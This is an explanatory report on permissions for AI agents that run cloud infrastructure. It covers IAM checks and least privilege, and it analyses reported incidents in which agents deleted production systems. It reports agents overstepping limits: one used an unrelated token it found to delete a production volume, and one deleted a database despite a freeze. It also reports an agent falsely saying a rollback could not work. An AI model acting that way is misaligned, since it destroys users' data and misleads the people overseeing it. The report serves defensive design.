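# Authorisation and permissions for AI agents that operate infrastructure

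## How is an infrastructure command authorised, and where does an AI agent fit in?

Authorisation is the decision whether a user or program may perform a given action on a given resource. Cloud providers and data centres make this decision every time someone creates a server, alters a network or deletes a database. Until recently, these commands came from engineers or from scripts that engineers had written, but AI agents now issue them too. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. An agent whose tools can act on running infrastructure is an operator, just as an engineer is, and it often works with the engineer's own permissions.

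Agents' infrastructure work ranges from diagnosis (reading logs and measurements to find out why a system is slow or down) through remediation, where the agent also applies the fix, to deploying new software. It is hard to establish how much of this work agents already do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists software deployment and security response only as potential uses, and asks organisations to report what they use agents for today. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which agents find and call tools. The survey found 177,436 tools created between November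 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that perform actions. This count measures what developers have built and is weak evidence of what runs in production systems.

### The control plane

The control plane is the set of interfaces through which operators create, configure and delete infrastructure. The term comes from network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes* by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A router's control plane creates and distributes the rules that its data plane follows to move packets. In a cloud, launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server and reads and writes to its disk belong to the data plane.

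Three ordinary infrastructure commands differ in how easily their effects can be undone. To restart a service on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines, an engineer sends a request that changes the stored description of the service. The control plane then replaces the running copies with fresh ones, and the service comes back by itself. To change a firewall rule on AWS, the engineer names a security group (AWS's term for a virtual firewall), a port and a range of network addresses. Opening a database to the whole internet takes no more typing than opening it to a single office. The engineer can withdraw the rule, but traffic may have passed in the meantime. To delete a storage volume, which is a virtual disk, the engineer gives its identifier. The volume's data is then gone unless somebody kept a copy.

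Some harmful commands never reach the cloud's control plane. An engineer who logs in to a machine can restart a program there, and a database client can drop a table. The operating system or the database checks these commands using its own accounts and keeps its own logs, so a restriction in the cloud's policies may not apply to them.

### From request to effect

The command `aws ec2 delete-volume --volume-id`, followed by an identifier such as `vol-01234567890abcdef`, deletes a storage volume. Four steps take place between entering the command and losing the volume.

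The first check is authentication, which establishes who is asking. AWS's *How IAM works* describes how the provider's Identity and Access Management (IAM) service does this. The command-line tool sends credentials with the request, and IAM matches them to a principal, the identity under which the system checks and logs the command. Much of the field's vocabulary still comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defines the principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. On AWS, the principal may be a named user or a role, which is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program takes on for a session, using temporary credentials.

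AWS then gathers the details of the request into a "request context", which contains the principal, the action, the resource, data about the resource such as its tags (labels the customer attaches), and circumstances such as the time and the sender's network address. IAM checks this context against the applicable policies. It denies every request by default, though requests from the account's root user are generally an exception. A policy that explicitly allows the action overrides the default, an explicit denial in any policy overrides every allowance, and an organisation can set outer limits that no individual allowance exceeds.

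AWS's *Processing the request context* gives an example of a policy that lets principals create one particular storage bucket, a container for files, if they are tagged with department 123. A creation request from a principal with that tag matches the policy. A request to delete the bucket does not match, and neither does a creation request from a principal who is tagged with department 321 or has no tag. For a given policy, the same context always produces the same answer. Similarly, a policy for volumes may allow deletion of one named volume, every volume with a certain tag, or all volumes in the account.

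The service then executes the command if its own conditions are met. According to AWS's reference page for this command, *DeleteVolume*, the volume must be in the "available" state, meaning not attached to a server, and deletion may take several minutes. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026) adds that the customer can later re-create the volume from a snapshot, a stored copy, if one exists. If the customer has set up a retention rule, the deleted volume goes to a recycle bin. Requiring the volume to be detached prevents some accidental deletions, but it doesn't test authority, because a principal with permission to detach volumes can detach the volume and then delete it.

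Last, the provider writes a log entry. AWS's logging service is CloudTrail, and *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields in each entry. They include the identity behind the request, the action and its parameters, the time, the sender's address, the client software, and an error message if the request failed, for example because it was not authorised.

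Other platforms follow much the same path. Kubernetes authenticates a request, checks it against policy and can keep an audit record, for both human users and service accounts (identities that belong to programs). It also adds a stage between the policy check and the change, called admission control, in which software modules can inspect the object that a request would create or modify, and then alter or reject the request. The order of precedence also differs. If an administrator has configured several authorisation modules, approval from any one of them is enough, but a single rejection at the admission stage stops the request.

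### An agent in front of the control plane

Suppose a company runs two copies of its system: staging, where engineers test changes, and production, which serves customers. Somebody tried to disconnect a database volume in staging from its server, and the volume has been stuck in the "detaching" state ever since. An engineer asks an AI agent to clear the stuck volume. The agent runs on the engineer's machine under the engineer's role, which can delete volumes in both staging and production because the same engineers look after both.

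The loop starts when the host program, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the engineer's request and a description of the available tools, one of which runs shell commands. The model then produces a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and its inputs, in this case a command that lists volumes and their states. Nothing has happened to any infrastructure yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything by itself; other code performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation.

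The host program runs the command. The AWS command-line tool finds the engineer's credentials on the machine and attaches them to the request, so the model can use them without having them in its text. AWS authenticates the engineer's role, checks the policy, and returns a list of volumes. The host program appends the list to the conversation, and the model writes its next call. That call might be a forced detachment, which AWS describes as a last resort because it can damage the file system or the data on it. The call after that might be `delete-volume` with an identifier from the list. Each command goes through the whole path from authentication to log entry.

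The control plane receives very little of this. Apart from parameters common to all requests, the deletion command takes only the volume's identifier and an optional dry-run flag. It has no parameter for the environment, so the word "staging" appears only in the conversation. If the model has picked a production volume from the list, the request differs from the correct one by a few characters of the identifier. A policy could distinguish the two volumes by a tag or by a separate account for each environment, but only if somebody has written such a policy. The dry-run flag would not catch the mistake, because on this command it tests only whether the principal holds the required permission, and the engineer's role would pass for both volumes.

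An agent that runs shell commands may not get a confirmation prompt that a person would see in a web console. The AWS console asks the user to type "delete" before the deletion goes ahead, but the command-line method that AWS documents has no such step.

The missing information is not in the log either. The entry for the deletion would show the engineer's role, the action, the identifier and a description of the client software, such as the AWS command-line tool on Linux. That description would ordinarily be the same whether the engineer typed the command or the agent produced it. None of the fields that AWS lists holds the reason for a request. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open problem and ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to tie those actions back to a human authorisation.

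Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to a separation of parties. The person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. Conventional access control involves fewer parties. When an engineer types the command, the same person sets the task and chooses the action, so checking the credential is a fair substitute for checking the decision. When an agent chooses the action, the check only shows whose credential the host program used. Whether the agent should be a principal in its own right is a separate design choice.

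### Instructions in a prompt and enforced rules

The engineer could add "do not touch production" to the request. This is worth adding because it changes what the model is likely to do, but it doesn't change what the control plane will accept. The instruction is input to the model and influences the next tool call along with the other text in that input. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or refuses a command.

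*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies a principle from computer security, where designers try to rest every guarantee on a small set of components that behave predictably. A language model is poorly suited to this role because the same prompt can yield different outputs and nobody can prove that the model will follow a rule in every case. A rule trained into it therefore holds only with some probability, which varies with the input. The paper gives the example of a monitor that refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time, leaving the remaining 1 per cent open to exploitation. The risk of accidental failure also accumulates. If an agent followed an instruction in 99 of every 100 cases where it mattered, and the cases were independent, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of breaking the instruction at least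 once in a hundred such cases.

The log files, web pages and support tickets that an agent reads may also contain hostile text that the model takes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre regards this as a residual risk that no product removes entirely (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*). It advises relying mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the language model that constrain what the system can do, and assuming that a successful attacker gets whatever the agent's tools can reach.

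Enforcement points include the cloud's policy check and the host program, if it refuses certain tool calls before they run. A filter in the host program covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run arbitrary shell commands on a machine that holds the credential may find a way around it. A deterministic policy can refuse to delete any volume with a production tag, whatever the prompt contains. But it cannot work out which of twenty staging volumes is the stuck one, and it does not protect a production volume that somebody forgot to tag. The engineer still depends on the model's judgement to choose among permitted actions, which is why Christodorescu and colleagues consider hardening the model valuable, even though it is rarely sufficient alone.

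### Least privilege, and what the engineer asked for

Least privilege, one of the eight design principles in the 1975 tutorial, means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The principle covers both programs and people, so it applies to AI agents as written.

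Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its "job" is hard to define in advance. An employee's job is a position that stays stable for months, so an administrator can assign permissions to match, but an agent's job is a single task that nobody can describe before the engineer types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one issue in GitLab, a website where teams manage code. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes. Booth and colleagues ask the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. In the staging case, the task needs power over one volume, but the role grants power over every volume in two environments.

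"Authorised" can mean that the system permits an action or that a person asked for it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Deleting a production volume would be authorised in the technical sense, because the principal is genuine, a policy allows the action and no policy denies it. It would not be authorised in the everyday sense, because the engineer asked for something else. The same mismatch can occur in staging. If "clear" meant that the agent should finish the detachment and keep the disk, an agent that deletes the disk has exceeded the request, even though it stayed within the environment the engineer named.

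If the engineer requests a deletion that the role does not permit, the request fails with an error and somebody corrects the policy. Excess permission produces no error. The 1975 tutorial observes that, in protection mechanisms generally, a mistake that refuses access is soon noticed, while one that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. The engineer's role may have included permission to delete production volumes for years before the agent inherited it, with no harm done and no error to draw attention to it.

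## What has gone wrong when agents held an operator's permissions?

At least four reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 describe an AI agent deleting a production system or database, and none mentions an attacker. In each case the agent had a working credential, and the infrastructure carried out its request. One agent ran under an engineer's role at Amazon, another found a token in a file, and the other two worked on databases their users had given them access to. The people and companies involved disagree about what caused the damage and about some of the facts, so it matters who supplied each detail.

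### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on the cloud, failed in one Chinese region in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times first reported the failure in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* presents the newspaper's report alongside Amazon's response. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

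The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools, including Kiro, as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. It added that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people, but here it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. On this account, Amazon had an approval rule, but nothing enforced it on the role Kiro was using.

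In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same event. It stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage or databases and no enquiries from customers. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

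Amazon's rebuttal is largely compatible with the newspaper's report. Both accept that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's role permitted more than anyone intended. The rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment, and it doesn't describe how engineers restored the service. The two sides mainly disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon is right that the policy check would have treated a person using the same role the same way. But a person might not have sent the same request, and The Verge's reporter doubted that an engineer would scrap and rebuild a system except in dire circumstances. Whether Amazon's argument justifies equal permissions for people and agents is a separate question.

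Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Users can change this default, and Amazon's statements do not describe how the engineer had configured Kiro that day. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

That employee counted at least two production outages. The other involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. Amazon told reporters that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", but in its rebuttal it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The employee's count and both of Amazon's statements could be true if the second incident hit an internal system, but Amazon has given too little detail to confirm that it did.

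After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. These measures are consistent with either a person's mistake or an agent's, since a second reviewer can catch both. The Decoder, however, argues that they are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

A month later the press reported another Amazon control, this one specifically for AI-assisted work. Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that stopped shoppers from checking out. According to a Financial Times report cited in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president in Amazon's retail business, wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

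The newspaper had also seen a briefing document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a later version no longer contained that reference. The article also cites internal documents, obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

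Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. Its denial in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* was narrower: it called it inaccurate to suggest that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change. Unlike the public reply, that statement is consistent with a new sign-off requirement for some AI-assisted changes. The reported rule remains disputed, so it isn't proof that Amazon imposed special approval on AI-assisted work.

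In the only incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have helped, because a person acted on the advice. Amazon adds that its systems allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have". In December, too, an operator's mistake had affected more than the company intended.

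### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026, and the next day its founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud platform that hosted PocketOS's systems.

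The agent needed a credential for this, and it found an API token (a string of characters that authenticates a program's requests) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The volume held production data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

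The deletion also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

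Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` on a production volume, and that Railway's programming interface deleted the volume at once. It adds that customers had 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it in Railway's web dashboard, but the agent's direct call had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

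Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that customers can restrict tokens to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest level. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But apart from a scheme for third-party applications, he lists no token restricted to particular operations, so an operator who managed production domains with an ordinary token could apparently still have deleted production volumes.

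They also differ on the backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate copies off site for disaster recovery for every customer, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. If so, Crane was wrong to think every recent copy was gone, though he could not have known this at the time.

Press reports conflict about the task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure and allowed it production-level access. Crane says that the task was in staging and that he did not know what the token could do. The task did concern staging and the token did reach production, but "allowed" suggests a decision that Crane denies having made.

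Reports also conflict about the recovery, probably because of when they were written. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the past months' data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his 27 April message announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that the customer is back up "with all their data". Crane's message confirms the recovery but does not give its extent, so the claim that nothing was missing depends on Railway's account.

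PocketOS had also relied on instructions. Crane says that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules and that Cursor's built-in prompt contained others. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, the system that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. A careful engineer would still have applied the rule's purpose, but the agent did not, and there was no enforcement point to back up the rule.

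Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Goudet Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, accuses Crane of trying to shift responsibility for his own decisions onto software. The facts partly support both charges, because PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and Railway made it easy to create such a token without noticing how much it could do.

### Two smaller database losses

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a company that hosts software and lets people create it by describing what they want. He reported that the agent deleted the application's production database even though he had told it to make no further changes. This restriction existed only as an instruction to the model. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad,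 acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

The database loss of July 2026 began with a command that sounds harmless. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. He connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

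The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, a toolkit that programs use to talk to databases, may need a "shadow database" for this, which is a disposable copy in which it replays the project's recorded changes from the beginning. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated records.

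Prisma explains that the toolkit wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The toolkit usually creates this database itself, but many hosting companies don't permit that, in which case the operator has to enter its address by hand. Prisma's documentation warned against entering the real database's address, but the software accepted it.

The command wiped all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated records did not mention them. The developer restored part of the content from backups and had to refill the rest of the site. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, he later recovered or rebuilt most of it. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced that version 8 of Prisma would have neither a shadow database nor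 a command for resetting a database.

This case shows a weakness in permitting commands by name. An administrator who let an agent "compare" but not "delete" would probably have allowed `migrate diff`, but one of the command's arguments made it dangerous. An account with read-only access to the live database would have blocked the erasure.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Task | Source of the agent's permissions | Destructive step | Missing check | Loss and recovery | Later change |
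|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | Access to the production database through Replit | Deletion of the database | Enforcement of the user's freeze on changes | Rollback restored the data | Automatic separation of development and production databases |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | "Certain changes", not specified further | An engineer's role, broader than intended | Deleting and recreating an environment, according to the Financial Times | A second person's approval | 13 hours' interruption in one region, according to the Financial Times; "extremely limited", according to Amazon | Mandatory peer review for production access |
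| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | `volumeDelete` on a production volume | Confirmation, delay, or a token limited to staging | More than 30 hours' disruption; Railway says it recovered all the data | 48-hour delay before deletion takes effect |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Reworking pages and repairing the database's structure | Direct connection to the live database | `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow | A separate test database, or a read-only account | 22 tables wiped; recovery partly from backups, partly by rebuilding | No shadow database in Prisma 8 |

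The agents did not have to break a technical control in any of these accounts. The PocketOS agent came closest, since it used a token that nobody had given it for the task, but the token was readable and Railway accepted it. The losses also depended on arrangements that existed before the agents, such as an over-broad role or backups stored beside the original data. A carelessly written script could have caused at least three of the losses, but it would not have searched an unrelated file for a token unless somebody had written it to do so.

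### What four cases cannot establish

The failure rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody has published the total number of agent sessions with production access. Four deletions in ten thousand sessions would be alarming, while four in a hundred million would suggest that agents seldom do this. A fair comparison with engineers would also need the rate at which they make similar mistakes on similar tasks with the same permissions. Amazon told reporters that it had not seen evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no rates with or without them. Ordinary logs are little help in measuring these rates because they may not distinguish an agent from the engineer whose role it uses.

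The cases are also not a representative sample. Crane wanted publicity and invited reporters to contact him. Companies that can keep a data loss private have good reason to do so, and commands that a policy refused don't make the news. Published incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often existing controls succeed.

The people and companies giving these accounts also have a stake in how the incidents are seen. Crane had consulted lawyers by the time he posted, and he blamed two suppliers in the post. Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's own agent and its other tools for agents. Amazon sells Kiro, and the Financial Times relied on employees it did not name. None of these accounts comes from an outside investigator who had the logs.

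Incident databases inherit these weaknesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports on the Cost Explorer outage. Three are news articles that repeat the Financial Times, one is Amazon's rebuttal, and one is a blog post. The five reports depend largely on one newspaper investigation and one company's reply, so they provide less corroboration than their number may suggest. The OECD entry on PocketOS shows how an early and possibly mistaken account of a data loss can remain in a catalogue after the data has been recovered.

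### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In its reply, the agent quoted its safety rules, listed the ones it had broken, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and news coverage around the world called it a "confession".

Goudet Alvim objects that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard, and the point behind the comparison is sound. When a user asks for an explanation, the model generates new text from the conversation so far rather than looking up a stored record of its reasons. By then the conversation contains the rules, the command, the news of the disaster and an angry question, so a fluent apology that cites the rules is a likely continuation whatever produced the command. People also give mistaken explanations of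 their own behaviour, but an investigator can at least question a person about memories of the event.

Some of what an agent writes afterwards can be checked, though a statement such as "I guessed" cannot. Logs can confirm whether the agent looked up the volume's environment before deleting the volume. Statements about the state of a system can also be tested. In the July 2026 case the agent reported that the database was destroyed, and the empty tables confirmed this. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback, which he discovered only by trying it.

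Sometimes the only evidence of what caused a failure is the agent's own explanation. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes finding an entire Supabase database empty after stopping a command. The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, replied that it had tried to reset an administrator's password and had accidentally deleted the tables. The loss may well be real, but the agent's reply alone can't establish the cause.

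### Vendors' counts and surveys

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells AI security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if the number alarms customers. A collection this large makes it harder to dismiss the four cases as flukes. But it does not count how often agents were used, so it cannot show how risky it is to let an agent operate infrastructure.

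The most widely quoted figures on agents' access come from the *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) by Teleport, which sells identity and access software for infrastructure. Teleport surveyed 205 security leaders and platform engineers. It reports that 70 per cent of them say AI systems have more access than a human in the same role, and 19 per cent say AI has significantly greater access. Elsewhere Teleport describes the 70 per cent finding as more privileged access than humans would get "to accomplish the same task". The two comparisons differ, because an agent might have less access than an engineer's whole role allows and still have far more than one task needs.

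Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that the survey also found an incident rate of 76 per cent at organisations with over-privileged AI, against 17 per cent at those that applied least privilege. Teleport calls the AI's level of access the most predictive factor it found.

The incident rates of 76 and 17 per cent almost certainly include suspected incidents. According to Teleport, 35 per cent of respondents had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24 per cent suspected one, 59 per cent in all. If 70 per cent of organisations had the higher rate and 30 per cent the lower, the average would be about 58 per cent, which is close to the total with suspicions and far above the confirmed figure. The same split would put about 60 organisations in the least-privilege group, so its 17 per cent rate would be based on roughly ten that reported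 an incident.

If the sample was fair, the gap between 76 and 17 per cent is too wide to be due to chance in a sample this size. But the same respondents gave both answers at one time, and the survey did not test what happens when an organisation reduces an agent's access. Organisations that apply least privilege may also be more careful in other ways, or may use AI for less dangerous work. Incidents could also affect the answers about access, since a security leader who has just traced an incident to an over-powerful account has good reason to say that AI has too much access.

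## How does an agent differ from a human who holds the same permissions?

The policy check treats an engineer and an agent with the same role alike, so any difference in risk comes from the requests they send. An administrator who gives an engineer a broad role usually expects the engineer to use little of it. The engineer works at typing speed, can look after only a few systems at once, and hesitates before sending a command that nobody can undo. These limits have reduced the damage that broad roles do, but they aren't written into the role's policy, so an agent that takes on the role gets the permissions without the same limits.

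### Speed and the time it takes to stop a mistake

Suppose an operator starts doing something harmful and carries on until somebody notices and intervenes. The harm done by then is roughly:

harm before interruption = actions per minute × average harm per action × minutes to detect and stop

Suppose an engineer performs one action a minute, an agent performs two a second, and stopping either takes ten minutes. The engineer gets through 10 actions and the agent gets through 1,200. If the average harm per action is the same, the agent does 120 times as much harm. To limit the agent to 10 actions, somebody would have to stop it within five seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an alert. The engineer's slower pace gives alarms time to go off and colleagues time to step in.

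Two actions a second is fast for a single agent. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents root access (unrestricted control of a machine) and the interfaces a human operator would use, then asked them to repair or deploy databases, storage clusters and similar systems. It logged 16,511 commands from 515 attempts, or about 32 per attempt, and attempts usually had a 30-minute limit. Agents therefore averaged about one command a minute or somewhat faster, which is close to the engineer's rate in the example. One attempt ran to 1,630 steps, nearly one a second if it kept to the usual limit.

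A company can reach two actions a second more easily by running 120 agents that each take one action a minute, or by letting one agent write a script. Engineers write scripts too, and a bad script can do the same damage whoever wrote it. But an engineer usually spends some time on a script and may try it on one machine first, whereas an agent can write a loop over every storage volume in an account and run it in the same step.

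An agent may also take longer than an engineer to notice a mistake. It reads the result of each command and can stop when something looks wrong. But if it has mistaken production for staging, a message that the deletion succeeded looks like progress. An engineer can make the same mistake, but can also learn from a dashboard, a phone call or a colleague that the website is down. An agent working unattended gets these signals only if somebody has connected it to them.

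The rate of actions makes no difference if the first command is harmful and nobody can reverse it, so a rate limit would not have saved the volume that PocketOS lost. The interval before the command does matter, because an engineer typing an identifier might look at it again. An agent's command normally runs as soon as the model has produced it, unless the host program makes it wait. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a reported case in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the path of a user's home directory incorrectly and ran a delete command on the directory itself. An engineer reading the command back might have noticed the wrong path.

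A pause before running a command helps only an operator who knows what to check. One InfraBench task involved a damaged database whose most recent changes were in a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database before copying that file can make the database software discard the changes. Gao and colleagues found this kind of destructive diagnosis in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and host program they tested. The command looks like a harmless read, so an engineer who did not know about the log could have paused for a minute and still run it. Conversely, an agent can make a useful check in very little time, such as running one more command to look up a volume's tags before deleting it.

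### Scale and the same mistake made many times

Even a small error rate makes an error likely over enough actions. If each action has a chance *p* of going wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As an illustration, let *p* be 1 in 10,000. An engineer who performs 50 actions has about a 0.5 per cent chance of making at least one error. An agent that performs 5,000 actions at the same error rate has about a 39 per cent chance. To match the engineer's 0.5 per cent, the agent would need an error rate of about one in a million.

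This comparison can overstate the agent's risk. If a company needs 5,000 actions, a hundred engineers who perform 50 each together have the same 39 per cent chance of an error. The agent adds risk when it takes more actions than an engineer would to finish the same task, or when it is so cheap to run that the company changes its infrastructure more often. Both are plausible, but the useful measure is errors per completed task, which the formula doesn't measure.

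A bigger problem is that copies of an agent are less independent of one another than human engineers are. Engineers differ in training and habits, so one may believe that a volume labelled "old" is safe to delete, while another has been caught out by that label before. Copies of one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a label that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

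Suppose each of a hundred copies of an agent looks after one customer's database and has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the label. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one customer loses a database, but almost no chance that more than five do. If the copies always err together, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 1 per cent chance that all hundred customers lose their databases on the same day. The average loss is one database in both cases, but a company can usually survive a few scattered losses and may not survive losing every customer's database at once. Shared errors also weaken redundancy. Keeping copies of a system in three regions protects it only if the three are unlikely to fail together, and three agents that apply the same wrong fix, one in each region, remove that protection.

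One InfraBench task shows that different models can miss the same step. The task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity and clients lost access to data. Finishing the job required restoring the server's identity and then clearing a marker that showed the incident was still open. Gao and colleagues ran 18 configurations three times each, and the marker was still there after 53 of the 54 attempts. The models came from several companies, so having another vendor's model check the work might not have caught the omission.

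Leaving a marker in place is far less serious than deleting a database, and the task's wording may partly explain the result. Still, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the agents did most of the repair well and nearly all of them left out the same step.

Corrections can reach copies of an agent more reliably than they reach a team of engineers. Engineers share lessons from their mistakes through conversation and training, and some colleagues never hear them. When a company corrects its agents' shared instructions, every copy reads the new version in its next session. However, any mistake in the new version reaches every copy just as quickly.

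### Permissions that people leave unused

Most excess permissions never cause trouble because nobody uses them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which identities used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. It also cites a finding that 99.8 per cent of 447,000 workflows (automatic jobs, such as testing new code) on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

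These figures show how much excess permission exists, but they are poor evidence that people hold back from using it. The vendor's "identities" may include programs as well as people. A GitHub workflow leaves permissions unused only because nobody wrote a step that needs them. An engineer may hold back because using a permission seems dangerous or improper, but may also leave it unused because the job never calls for it or because the engineer doesn't know about it.

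An agent weakens all of these limits. It chooses its steps during the task instead of following a fixed script, so it can use permissions that nobody planned for it to use. It may also know commands that the engineer has never needed. At PocketOS, Crane did not know what his token could do, so its most dangerous permission went unused until an agent found it.

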